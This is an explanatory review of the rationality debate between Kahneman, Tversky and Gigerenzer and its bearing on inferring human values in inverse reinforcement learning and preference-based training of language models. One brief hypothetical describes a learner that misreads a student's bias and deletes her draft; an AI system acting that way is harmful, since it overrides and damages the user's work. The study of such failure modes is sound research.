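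In 2003 Kahneman allowed that some choices that violate expected utility theory have "considerable normative appeal". For example, many people would rather draw from an urn that they know is half red and half black than from one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins the prize. But he thought that nobody could defend choices that change with the wording of a problem. Gigerenzer defends many of these choices, arguing that the wording conveys information, so here the two men disagreed about whether particular responses are mistakes.

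Kahneman and Gigerenzer also disagreed about what psychology should produce. Kahneman told Herfeld that science "is about making discoveries, it is not about having a theory". Gigerenzer recalled more than thirty years later that, after his 1990 talk at Stanford, Tversky said he had only empirical generalisations and no theory, so nobody could refute his ideas. This is an opponent's recollection, but it fits Kahneman's remark. Gigerenzer wants models precise enough to predict when a heuristic will succeed or fail. More experiments could show that such models are useful, but they could not convince someone with Kahneman's aims that lacking one is a serious fault.

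### Compatible views, or rival ones?

According to Hortal (2025), in *Rationality wars*, the philosopher Thomas Sturm suggested in 2012 that the apparently conflicting views might be compatible layers of a broader theory of rationality. But Sturm also noted that the two sides disagree about what counts as good evidence and a proper experiment. Gigerenzer illustrates how much the methods changed with a study that Tversky published with his doctoral supervisor in 1966, which gave each of 24 participants 1,000 trials in which to learn. The written problems that Tversky and Kahneman used later took a few minutes and gave people no chance to learn. Psychologists who accept all the published results can still reach different views of human reasoning if they disagree about which of these methods is a fair test.

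Hortal thinks the 2002 paper underestimates how deep the disagreement goes. In his view, Kahneman and Gigerenzer use different scientific concepts of rationality, each valid for its own purposes, and both go wrong when they treat their own concept as the only one. He compares this to a student who is asked to analyse a sentence on the blackboard and says it consists of calcium carbonate, which is true of the chalk but answers a different question.

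This is a helpful way to think about policy. An employer who wants people to save for retirement can enrol them automatically, as followers of Kahneman might recommend, and also teach them a simple rule such as saving 15% of their pay, which is closer to Gigerenzer's approach. But the blackboard comparison does not fit the dispute about Linda. If a participant understood the question as Kahneman and Tversky meant it and still chose the feminist bank teller, Kahneman and Tversky say that she made a mistake and Gigerenzer denies it, and the fact that they use different concepts does not make both sides right.

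Both sides now accept that people regularly get some problems wrong, that heuristics often work well, and that probability theory is the right guide when all the possibilities and their probabilities are known. Some of this agreement is old. Hortal points out that in 1973 Tversky and Kahneman called availability an "ecologically valid clue" to frequency. The two sides still disagree about whether the norms of probability theory apply to every judgment about a single event, when a change of wording gives people a good reason to choose differently, and how precise a theory of heuristics has to be.

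The two sides also disagree about whether people can learn to do better. Kahneman said in 2009 that it takes an enormous amount of practice to change one's intuition, while Gigerenzer points out that almost all the gynaecologists he trained learned in an hour to interpret a screening result. Both could be right, because learning a method is different from changing an intuition. A doctor may learn to calculate the right figure and still feel that it ought to be much higher, but her patients will get better advice if she remembers to do the calculation.

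## Inferring values by assuming a rational planner

The psychologists assumed that their participants wanted to get the answer right, and asked how well they reasoned. Economists and computer scientists often try instead to infer what people value from what they choose. To do this, they usually assume that people choose more or less rationally. A traveller who takes the cheaper of two flights presumably cares about money, but her choice doesn't show this if she misread the prices or picked at random.

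One reason to infer people's values is to give a computer program a goal. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function defines how much each outcome is worth. This function is easy to write for chess, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but much harder to write for a task like scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore starts with what people do and infers a reward function that would explain it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published use of the method. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

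### The formula for noisy but rational choice

Nobody always picks the best option, so these methods allow for error. The usual assumption is that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(b × value), where exp(x) means the number 2.718 raised to the power x. For two options, this gives:

odds of choosing the second = exp(b × (value of the second − value of the first))

The number b measures how reliably a person picks the better option. If b is 0, he chooses at random. If the second option is worth 1 more than the first, he chooses it 73% of the time when b is 1 and 95% of the time when b is 3.

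Brian Ziebart and his colleagues brought this assumption into inverse reinforcement learning in 2008 and applied it to whole courses of action. Training language models on human preference ratings also uses it. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then use the formula to fit a reward function, so that the difference between two answers' rewards predicts which one raters pick, and train the language model to give answers that score highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward function, but Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that it assumes the same link between choices and values. Economists have used the formula for longer, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces these methods back to Daniel McFadden's work in 1974.

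Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the exponential from two main assumptions, partly following an argument Duncan Luce published in 1959. First, how much more often a person chooses one option than another depends only on the difference between the options' values, whatever else is available. If a difference of 1 makes an option three times as likely, a difference of 2 must then make it nine times as likely, and only an exponential fits this pattern for every difference. Second, the person is more likely to choose better options, so b is positive. Pitis recommends these assumptions for designing artificial agents, not for describing people, and notes that the first fails when some options are very similar.

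The second assumption matters more here. With a positive b, people can make mistakes, but they choose the better of two options more than half the time. Wason's task and the Linda problem became famous because most people gave what psychologists considered the wrong answer. Someone who applies the formula to such results without changing anything else has to conclude that the popular answer is the better one.

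There is also some doubt about what b measures. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually attribute the apparent randomness to things the observer cannot see. A traveller who takes the slow road may, for instance, be visiting her sister on the way. On this view she makes no mistake, and a low b reflects the observer's ignorance.

### One bet, four explanations

Suppose many people choose between two bets about Linda, like those Tversky and Kahneman offered their students. The first bet pays 10 if she is a bank teller, which has a 5% chance of being true. The second pays 10 if she is a feminist bank teller, which has a 4% chance. On average the first bet is worth 0.50 and the second 0.40, but 80% of people choose the second.

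The odds in favour of the second bet are 4 to 1, and exp(1.386) is 4, so b times the difference in value has to be 1.386. If people care only about money and know the chances, the difference is −0.10, so the product is negative for any positive b. The learner has to allow b to be negative or change another assumption. The table shows four ways to do this.

| Explanation | Value of the first bet | Value of the second bet | Difference | b |
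|---|---|---|---|---|
| People value the feminist label at 1.49 | 0.50 | 0.40 + 1.49 = 1.89 | 1.39 | 1 |
| People choose against their own interest | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −13.9 |
| People think a feminist bank teller is likelier by 0.14 (19% against 5%) | 0.50 | 1.89 | 1.39 | 1 |
| People read the first bet as "bank teller and not a feminist" (1%) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 4.6 |

All four explanations fit the 80% exactly, but the best way to help these people depends on which one is true. If they value the label, they should get the second bet. Under the other three explanations they want the money, so the first bet is better for them.

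The data determine only the product of b and the difference in value, so where b is 1 in the table, that is only a convenient choice. If b were 10, a label worth 0.24 would be enough, or a belief that the second bet has a 6.4% chance instead of 4%.

Tversky and Kahneman would favour explaining the behaviour by mistaken beliefs, and Gigerenzer would favour explaining it by a misreading. Cohen could also accept a misreading, because it leaves people's competence intact.

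A learner that assumes people choose rationally, understand the bets and know the chances will conclude that participants enjoyed betting on feminists, which none of the main parties claimed. Thagard and Nisbett warned against this sort of charity. Nor did anyone suggest that people were trying to lose, and the usual formula rules this out only because its users require b to be positive.

The 1.49 may reflect some people's habit of ticking the more detailed option, whatever it is about, rather than something they value. Xing adds a term for such habits to the formula and lets b vary between comparisons, depending on how much attention the rater pays. If raters consistently lean towards a familiar format, a learner using the ordinary formula can fit their choices perfectly and will treat the habit as part of what they want.

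When attention varies, a learner can also mistake a large difference in value for a small one. Suppose 55% of raters prefer one answer to another. The answers may differ in value by 0.2 while b is 1, or they may differ by 2 while b is only 0.1, because the worse answer contains a serious error that few raters notice. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot in general separate values, attention and defaults, however many a learner collects.

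### Why more behaviour does not settle it

The learner in this example knows about only one choice. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show that even knowing everything a person would do in every situation is not enough to infer the person's values. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents the person's values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since a planner can produce the person's behaviour whatever the reward function is.

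For example, Dennett's man under the tree might want to stay dry and have a planner that achieves his goals, or he might want to get wet and have a planner that prevents him from achieving them.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce the explanation, and they find that some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are very simple. In one, the person values nothing and just follows a list of what to do. In another, he values doing exactly what he does and is perfectly rational. In a third, he hates doing exactly what he does and always does what he hates most. Each of these needs little more than a description of his behaviour. Every explanation has to contain enough information to generate that behaviour, so none can be much simpler than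 these three.

We also cannot use simplicity to distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of everything a person values and replace a planner that seeks the highest value with one that seeks the lowest, the behaviour stays the same. In the formula, the two changes cancel because b × value equals (−b) × (−value). The new explanation is also about as simple, since a program that finds the smallest number in a list is about as short as one that finds the largest.

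Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation would be more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong every bias is in every situation. For example, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They call this claim a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of their case. Human behaviour is complex too, and a sensible account of values and biases might still be the shortest way to generate it. A similar argument could be made that the simplest physics is a list of everything that ever happens, but few physicists would stop looking for simple laws because of it.

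The problem of reversed values does not depend on the conjecture. In physics, swapping the names "positive" and "negative" for electric charge throughout a theory would do no harm, because the theory would make the same predictions. Two explanations that attribute opposite values to a person also make the same predictions about what he will do, but a machine that acted on the wrong one would give him the opposite of what he wants.

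Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as approximately rational, and that it cannot get these from observation. They compare this to David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions.

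This supports one part of Dennett and Davidson's view, that behaviour is evidence about beliefs and desires only if we assume something about how they combine to produce it. But the theorem does not show that we have to assume rationality, let alone that people are rational. If we had reason to assume a planner with a particular bias, we could infer values equally well.

### Evidence that would separate the four explanations

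With a few such assumptions, further evidence about the Linda bets becomes useful. Suppose that people like money, that b and the worth of the label stay the same from one choice to the next, and that people believe the chances they are told. The formula then gives these predictions:

| Test | Values the label | Chooses against interest | Mistaken belief | Misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer 2 or 1 for certain: share who take 2 | 73% | one in a million | 73% | 99% |
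| Cut both prizes from 10 to 1: share who choose the second bet | 81% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Add "whether or not she is a feminist" to the first bet: share who choose the second | 80% | 80% | 80% | 39% |
| State the chances, 5% and 4%: share who choose the second bet | 80% | 80% | 48% | 39% |

For example, adding "whether or not" raises the first bet's value from 0.10 to 0.50 for people who had misread it. The second bet is then worth 0.10 less than the first, so with a b of 4.6 the odds of choosing it are exp(−0.46), or 0.63 to 1, a probability of 39%. Smaller prizes identify people who value the label, because the label is worth as much to them as before while the money matters less.

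Nearly everyone would take 2 rather than 1. This would rule out the idea that people choose against their interest. It would also suggest that b is well above 1, in which case a smaller mistake about the chances, or a smaller liking for the label, would explain the 80%. Real participants would probably be a mixture, since adding "whether or not" to Tversky and Kahneman's rating task removed only some of the errors.

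These tests still depend on the assumptions. Someone who disliked money and always chose what he liked least would also take the 2, and none of his choices would reveal this.

*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) proves that both values and beliefs can be inferred from choices if they are studied in order. Choices between guaranteed outcomes reveal values, and then choices between a bet and a lottery with known chances reveal beliefs. If a man prefers the bet on a feminist bank teller to any lottery with less than a 19% chance of winning the same prize, and otherwise prefers the lottery, he presumably thinks the bet has a 19% chance. The proof assumes that he chooses what is best given his beliefs, so it would not work for someone who also liked the bet for its label.

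Researchers could also ask people for probabilities. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) explains that it is harder to work out people's beliefs from their choices between two options than from the probabilities they report. Someone who has to guess which of two cages some balls came from will choose cage A whether she thinks it 55% or 95% likely, so her beliefs may be wrong even though her choices are the best possible. But Gigerenzer thinks that people asked for probabilities may not take "probable" in the mathematical sense.

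*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) analyses raters who judge an AI system by what they believe it did. Even if the learner knows exactly how raters form these beliefs, it may still be unable to infer some of their values from their ratings. For example, if raters never notice whether a program saves their files, the learner cannot tell from their ratings how much they care about having them saved.

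Evidence about how someone decides can reveal goals that their behaviour alone does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she decides to stay in. She may want to win money and think she probably will because her cards are good. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he will because he seems confident. These goals are opposites in this hand, yet they lead to the same move. If we could observe whether she was reasoning from the cards or from Bob's manner, we could tell which goal she had, provided we knew which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob.

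Short of that, researchers can measure how long people take to choose and where they look. In a set of perceptual comparisons, Xing found that response times carried information about how much two options differed, while single choices did not. Quick and slow answers may therefore deserve different weight. But a slow answer could mean that the options were close or that the difference was hard to find, so interpreting even this evidence requires an assumption about how people decide.

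### What each side would assume

The two sides were not arguing about how to infer values. Still, each position in the dispute suggests a different planner.

Cohen's position suggests a sound planner that sometimes lapses. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a somewhat similar model to estimate what language models value from how they play a repeated game. It estimates their values together with the precision of their choices, their tendency to repeat themselves, their short-sightedness and their lapses. This works well if errors are scattered. But if a lapse is a random pick between two bets, even people who lapsed every time would choose the worse bet only half the time, so lapses alone cannot explain the 80%.

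If everyone misread the first bet, however, a sound planner would always choose the second, and lapses on 40% of occasions would reduce the share choosing it to 80%. Otherwise, Cohen would have to call the result a cognitive illusion, a lapse that nearly everyone makes in the same direction. A learner would then need a list of illusions, which is very close to what his opponents would recommend.

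Following Tversky and Kahneman, the learner could assume a planner with specific biases. For instance, a person's estimate of a chance might be a weighted average of the true chance and a measure of resemblance. Suppose Linda's resemblance to a bank teller is 0.1 and to a feminist bank teller 0.5. With a b of 1, people who gave resemblance a weight of 36% and the true chance 64% would choose the second bet 80% of the time. The learner could then correct for the bias and conclude that they only wanted the money. But it would need to know the weight, which may differ from problem to problem.

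Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use the Linda problem to introduce a simpler version of this idea. They have a language model judge how likely a rater's choice is to reflect a bias, and they lower b for that choice instead of modelling the bias itself. If 80 of 100 raters choose the feminist bank teller and each gets a b of 0.1, while the other 20 get a b of 1, the learner will favour the plain bank teller, because 20 × 1 is more than 80 × 0.1. In their main test, with three biased ratings for every unbiased one, the resulting model gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with about 2% when b was the same for every rating.

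Horter and colleagues simulated the biased ratings, however, so they knew which answers were biased. With real raters, the method depends on a judge who already knows which answer is right. If Gigerenzer is right about how some people read the question, the method throws away sensible judgments. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have found people to be less rational. The hot hand is a reason for caution about that reply, because the experimenters themselves were mistaken for about thirty years.

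Gigerenzer's position suggests a planner that uses different heuristics in different environments. Imagine a man who chooses a flat by rent, and considers the distance to work only if the rents are equal. His choices between flats with different rents are no evidence of how much he cares about distance, because he didn't consider it when making them. Someone who fits the usual formula to his choices may therefore wrongly conclude that he hardly cares about distance. A learner who knew his rule would look only at his choices between flats with equal rents, or would ask him. It would also have to know when he uses this rule and when he uses another, and Gigerenzer's models are not yet complete enough to predict that for most choices.

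This approach would also account for what people learn from how a question is worded. If a patient's decision about an operation depends on whether the doctor mentions survival or death, the usual formula has to treat the difference as noise or as a change in values. A learner following Gigerenzer would instead model what the patient inferred from the doctor's choice of words.

A related problem arises when people are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the usual formula describes how people fall short of the best result but leaves out how they learn. It therefore also assumes that people's estimates of what is good for them become accurate over time, so their early choices reveal less about their values than later ones.

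Stich's account of interpretation suggests that we assume other people's planners are like our own. This explains why nobody takes seriously the idea that people choose against their interest in the Linda bets. We can imagine being drawn to the feminist bank teller, but we cannot imagine wanting money and trying to avoid it. Stich's account also fits Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone.

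But an answer based on similarity depends on the observer. In *Reply to Egan*, Stich says that on his account, descriptions of people's beliefs are vague, sensitive to context and relative to the observer. If descriptions of values work the same way, two observers could infer different values from the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A machine is in a worse position than either group, since its way of choosing may not resemble anyone's. To make up for this, its designers would have to build in a model of how people choose, and they would need to decide which of the other three models to use.

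## What happens when the rationality assumption is wrong or replaced

Any model of choice that designers build into a learner will be wrong in places. Researchers can't easily use real people to test how much these errors matter, because nobody knows people's true values, and an experimenter who inferred them from behavior would rely on the assumptions she wanted to test. Most researchers have therefore simulated people, whose values and biases they could choose. The main simulations date from 2015 to 2022, and theorems from 2024 and 2026 qualify their results.

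### Temptation and a closed noodle shop

Many people would rather have $100 now than $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Hyperbolic discounting describes this pattern by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + k × delay. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, which is less than the immediate $100. When both rewards are a month away, the $100 is worth $3.23 and the $110 is worth $3.44, so the preference reverses. People who discount this way make plans they later abandon.

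Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for this. In their example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and goes in. Suppose the cafe is worth 12 to her and the donuts 6, and she starts six steps from the cafe and three from the donut shop. If k is 1 per step, the cafe is worth 12/7, or about 1.7, at the start and the donuts 6/4, or 1.5, so she heads for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, the donuts are worth 6 and the cafe only 12/4, or 3, so she goes in. A learner that assumes Alice is consistent will infer that she prefers donuts, although she values the cafe twice as much.

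Someone who expects to be tempted by a donut shop may take a longer route to the cafe to avoid it. The same detour would also make sense for someone heading for a noodle shop they didn't know was closed, so the learner computes the probability of each combination of values, beliefs and discounting.

In one test, a character chose the donut shop twice and the cafe once, taking the detour on the way to the cafe. The learner gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the cafe, while a version without temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues then asked 50 people, and 27 of them (54%) said the cafe, which is hardly different from chance. Another experiment gives better support. After seeing earlier trips that suggested Alice liked the cafe, 120 people rated several explanations of her visit to the donut shop or of the detour. They rated temptation highest.

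### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that a learner can often infer more about a person's values from irrational behaviour than from rational behaviour. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and random error, and gave the learner a correct model of each. In small artificial environments, seven of the eight were more informative than rational behaviour, provided the bias had the right strength and the learner saw enough behaviour.

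In the formula for noisy choice, people pick the better of two options more reliably when the difference in value is larger, so we can infer how strongly they prefer the better one from how often they pick the worse one. A perfectly rational person picks the better option every time, so her choices show which option she prefers but not how strongly.

Biases can also reveal values that good planning would hide. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into traffic, each with one of four sets of values, some of which put more weight on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their values, so watching them removed only 0.3% of the learner's uncertainty about their values. Drivers who planned three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so watching them removed about half of the uncertainty.

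These results are another answer to Dennett's worry that we could predict nothing about people without assuming they are rational. If we know how someone goes wrong, their mistakes can even be better evidence of what they want than rational choices would be.

However, the learner's model of people has to include the bias. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated biased people as noisily rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guesses. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because she never notices a larger one further away. The learner will then infer that the distant reward is not worth much more to her.

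An approximately correct model often helped a good deal. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did better than one that assumed people were rational. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build Kahneman and Tversky's findings into a learner. But real people have several biases at once, and a learner may not know which ones are at work.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give an example of what can go wrong when a learner assumes the wrong bias. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but she has underestimated the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A learner that knows only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write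 it again.

### Does a small error in the model matter?

No model of people will ever be perfect, and even a small error in the model can lead to large errors in the values inferred from it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first prove that however close a model is to a person's behaviour, one can construct a case in which the inferred values are very far from the true ones. The construction is artificial, though, because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that the learner happens to see.

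Hong and colleagues then prove a more hopeful result for people whose choices respond smoothly to their values. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to them must never lead them to switch to vanilla. Under a precise version of this condition:

expected squared error in the values ≤ (2/c) × average gap between real and assumed behaviour

Here c measures how sharply choices depend on values. If a better model halves the gap in behaviour, the largest possible error also halves.

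Hong and colleagues also tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that modeled them as nearly perfect pilots wrongly inferred where they were trying to land. The learner's error shrank steadily as its model was made more like the real players. But it had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, and all the players had the same goal.

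Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object that Hong and colleagues assume only one set of values fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that they measure error by the numerical distance between two reward functions. If one function gives cake 0.01 and fruit −0.01, and another gives the reverse, the numbers are very close, but the functions rank the foods in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead measure error on a scale from 0, when two functions rank courses of action the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders.

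On this scale, Skalse and Abate prove that even the slightest mistake about how much a person discounts the future can produce an error of at least 0.5. For example, suppose a learner assumes that someone discounts the future by 10% a day. It will expect him to be indifferent to a deal that pays $100 now and costs $110 tomorrow. The values it infers for him can include deals like this of any size, because under its assumption they would not affect his behaviour. But if he discounts by 11%, the deal is worth 100 − 110/1.11, or about 90 cents. A deal ten thousand times as large is worth about $9,000, which could outweigh everything else the learner has inferred. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for mistakes about what a person's actions lead to.

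Hong and colleagues, by contrast, prove that a small mistake about discounting leads to a small error. The two results are compatible because their assumptions differ. Skalse and Abate let the reward function take any form, including one full of enormous deals that seem to cancel out. Such deals can't arise if we know that a player only wants to land on a pad somewhere. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their results, but the limits must not exclude the person's true values. That is easy to ensure in a game, but much harder when the reward function has to cover everything a person cares about.

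They also prove that small errors in observing behaviour can matter. By the usual formula, someone who picks an option 50.1% of the time slightly prefers it, and someone who picks it 49.9% of the time slightly prefers the alternative. A tiny error in the count can therefore reverse the inferred preference. This does little harm if the person is almost indifferent, but it may do a great deal if he cares which option he gets and was hardly paying attention when he chose.

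A learner that assumes the wrong value of b will still rank everything correctly, because the mistake multiplies all the inferred values by the same factor. This holds only if b is positive and the same for every choice. The ranking can be wrong if raters' attention varies or if most people make errors in the same direction.

The usual model is also wrong for people who are still learning a task. Hong and colleagues simulated such people in Lunar Lander and found that the algorithm inferring their values made larger errors the more their behaviour differed from a good player's. Some theorems in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* guarantee that a particular method will recover the values of someone who improves over time, and others prove that no such guarantee is possible.

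### Learning the biases from behaviour

Designers could have the learner infer people's biases instead of choosing a model of them in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that this is impossible without any assumptions, so Shah and colleagues tried two modest ones. In one version, the learner was given the person's values for some tasks, along with data on how she pursued them. In the other, it started with a model in which she planned almost perfectly, then adjusted the model to fit her behaviour. Both versions also assumed that she planned in the same way in every task.

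Shah and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of people moving around a 14-by-14 grid where some squares contained rewards or penalties. The twelve were a perfect planner, five biased planners, and a noisy version of each. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the values that each learner inferred. The first four learners used a neural network to imitate the person's planning, and the last used an exact calculation.

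| Learner's model of the person | All twelve kinds | Perfect planner | Noisy version of the perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Noisy planning | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learned, with values known for some tasks | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learned, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Perfect planning, calculated exactly | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

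Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming either standard model. But Shah and colleagues concluded that the imprecision of neural networks outweighed this benefit, because the exact calculation did so much better on the perfect planner. The exact calculation also did better on all five biased planners without noise, even though it had the wrong model of them. But it failed so badly on some of the noisy planners that it did much worse on average than the learned models. Their conclusion therefore seems too pessimistic for a learner that doesn't know what kind of person it is watching. An exact calculation that allowed for noise might have done better than both.

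When Shah and colleagues removed the starting assumption of near-perfect planning and gave the learner no known values, the score fell to 2.6%. The learner could still predict people's actions but could not infer what they wanted. Assuming rationality is useful here, even if the assumption is false, because it gives the learner a starting point. Thagard and Nisbett similarly recommended that psychologists presume people are rational until they had evidence of how people reached their answers.

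### Errors as economy of effort

Another approach, which psychologists call "resource-rational", is to assume that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. Suppose that another minute's thought would raise a person's chance of picking the better of two bets from 70% to 90%. If the bets differ in value by 10 cents, the minute is worth 2 cents, and it is sensible to guess. If they differ by $100, the minute is worth $20. A learner built on this assumption could treat a quick choice as evidence that the person thought little was at stake.

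The short-sighted people in these simulations are a simple example. Shah and colleagues attribute planning only a few steps ahead to limited computation. The driver who plans three steps ahead has the same limit, and it made her values easier to infer.

But a model of this kind predicts that people will make fewer mistakes when the stakes rise, and the classic experiments give little support to that prediction. Cash prizes did not eliminate overconfidence, and students who could win money on the dice problem did no better than those who could not. A defender could answer that people use past experience to decide how hard to think, and that the students had no experience suggesting this problem needed more thought. That may be true, and it makes the view similar to Gigerenzer's idea that heuristics suit the environments in which people normally use them.

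Researchers using resource-rational models can also make any mistake look sensible, including turning over the 4 in Wason's task, if they are free to assume that thinking takes as much effort as they like. The models are informative only if researchers can measure that effort separately, for example from how long people spend on other problems.

### How language models and people interpret choices

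Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested whether language models have learned a realistic picture of how people choose from the great deal of human writing they are trained on. They asked five models from 2024 to predict what real participants had done in 9,831 choices between gambles, and compared the predictions with the simple rule of taking the gamble that pays more on average.

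People's choices correlated at 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting those choices, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with the choices themselves. Without the reasoning, its predictions followed the rule much less closely but also matched people's choices less well. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers came closer to what humans had done.

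The result shows that these models predicted people would maximise their average winnings far more than people do. Describing this as "more rational" is slightly misleading. Someone who prefers a certain $5 to an even chance of $11 isn't maximising average winnings, but may just dislike risk, which decision theory allows. A learner that relied on these models could wrongly infer from a cautious choice that the person disliked whatever the riskier option offered.

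Models fitted to people's choices can avoid this mistake. Joshua Peterson and his colleagues showed in 2021 that fairly simple machine-learning models could predict choices in the dataset these gambles come from, and Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz later did about as well by training a language model on it. Centaur is a more recent model of this kind. But accurate prediction does not separate values from biases. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes she could stop. A model could predict every cigarette she smokes without identifying her wish to quit.

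Liu and colleagues also gave the language models the opposite task of inferring what someone likes from what they chose. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.95 with those of a model that assumes rational choice, and at 0.97 with people's inferences in a 2017 study by Alan Jern and colleagues. So people, too, seem to assume that others are more rational than they really are when interpreting their choices.

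This seems to conflict with the experiments of Evans and colleagues, whose participants readily attributed a visit to the donut shop to temptation. But temptation is a familiar weakness, and some of the participants had seen signs of it. Perhaps people assume others choose sensibly unless they recognise a mistake they might make themselves, as Stich's account of interpretation suggests.

The finding also makes these methods harder to test. If people overestimate one another's rationality, a learner can agree with them almost perfectly and still be wrong. Evans and colleagues judged their learner partly by whether it agreed with people, and they acknowledged that the field needed other standards.

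### A rational agent inside the person?

All these methods assume that there is something the person really wants, which her biases distort. Some economists assume the same when they advise governments. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and they see no good reason to believe that such an agent exists.

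Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes whichever comes first in the display, cake or fruit. He knows what both foods are and has made no error of logic. Even if we call the effect of the display a bias, he may have no hidden preference that we could recover by removing it. The food has to be in some order, and correct reasoning does not tell him which food to prefer.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents the difficulty as a conflict between the principle that a person's true preferences do not depend on context and the principle that we should respect what people choose. If the man's choices change with the display, we cannot accept both principles without exception. Economists therefore have to decide which to rely on, and his behaviour does not determine which they should choose.

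After the philosopher Daniel Hausman answered Infante and colleagues, they acknowledged in their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), that he did not fully endorse the approach they were criticising. (An "Econ" is the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks.) A later defence, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, distinguishes procedural rationality, which means reasoning in the right way, from structural rationality, which means having preferences that fit together. On the structural view, an economist who corrects someone's preferences only asks what they would be if they were coherent, so she need not assume that the person has a flawless reasoner inside.

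This removes the inner agent, but it does not resolve the cafeteria case. The man would be equally coherent whether he always took the cake or always took the fruit. To choose between the two, we need further evidence, such as whether he later regrets taking the cake.

The objection is much weaker when people have false beliefs, because they would make the corrected choice themselves if they knew the truth. Someone walking to a closed noodle shop wants noodles, and will turn round as soon as she learns that it is closed. People who bet on the feminist bank teller because they misjudge her chances may also change their bet once they see the mistake. Temptation is an intermediate case. The learner built by Evans and colleagues treats Alice's undiscounted values as her real ones, which seems right if she regrets the donut but is less clearly right if she does not.

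The idea of an inner rational agent repeats much of Cohen's view. He also thought that people have a sound core, their competence, and that their errors come from things that interfere with it. Defenders of either view can dismiss any evidence against the core by attributing it to interference. It is odd that economists reached this position through the work of Kahneman and Tversky, whose findings Cohen was trying to explain away.

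Cohen made a claim about inference and took his norms from ordinary people's intuitions, whereas the economists make a claim about preferences and take their norm of consistency from decision theory. The economists have to believe that there is a fact about what people would want if they reasoned well, but not that people could reason well if nothing interfered.

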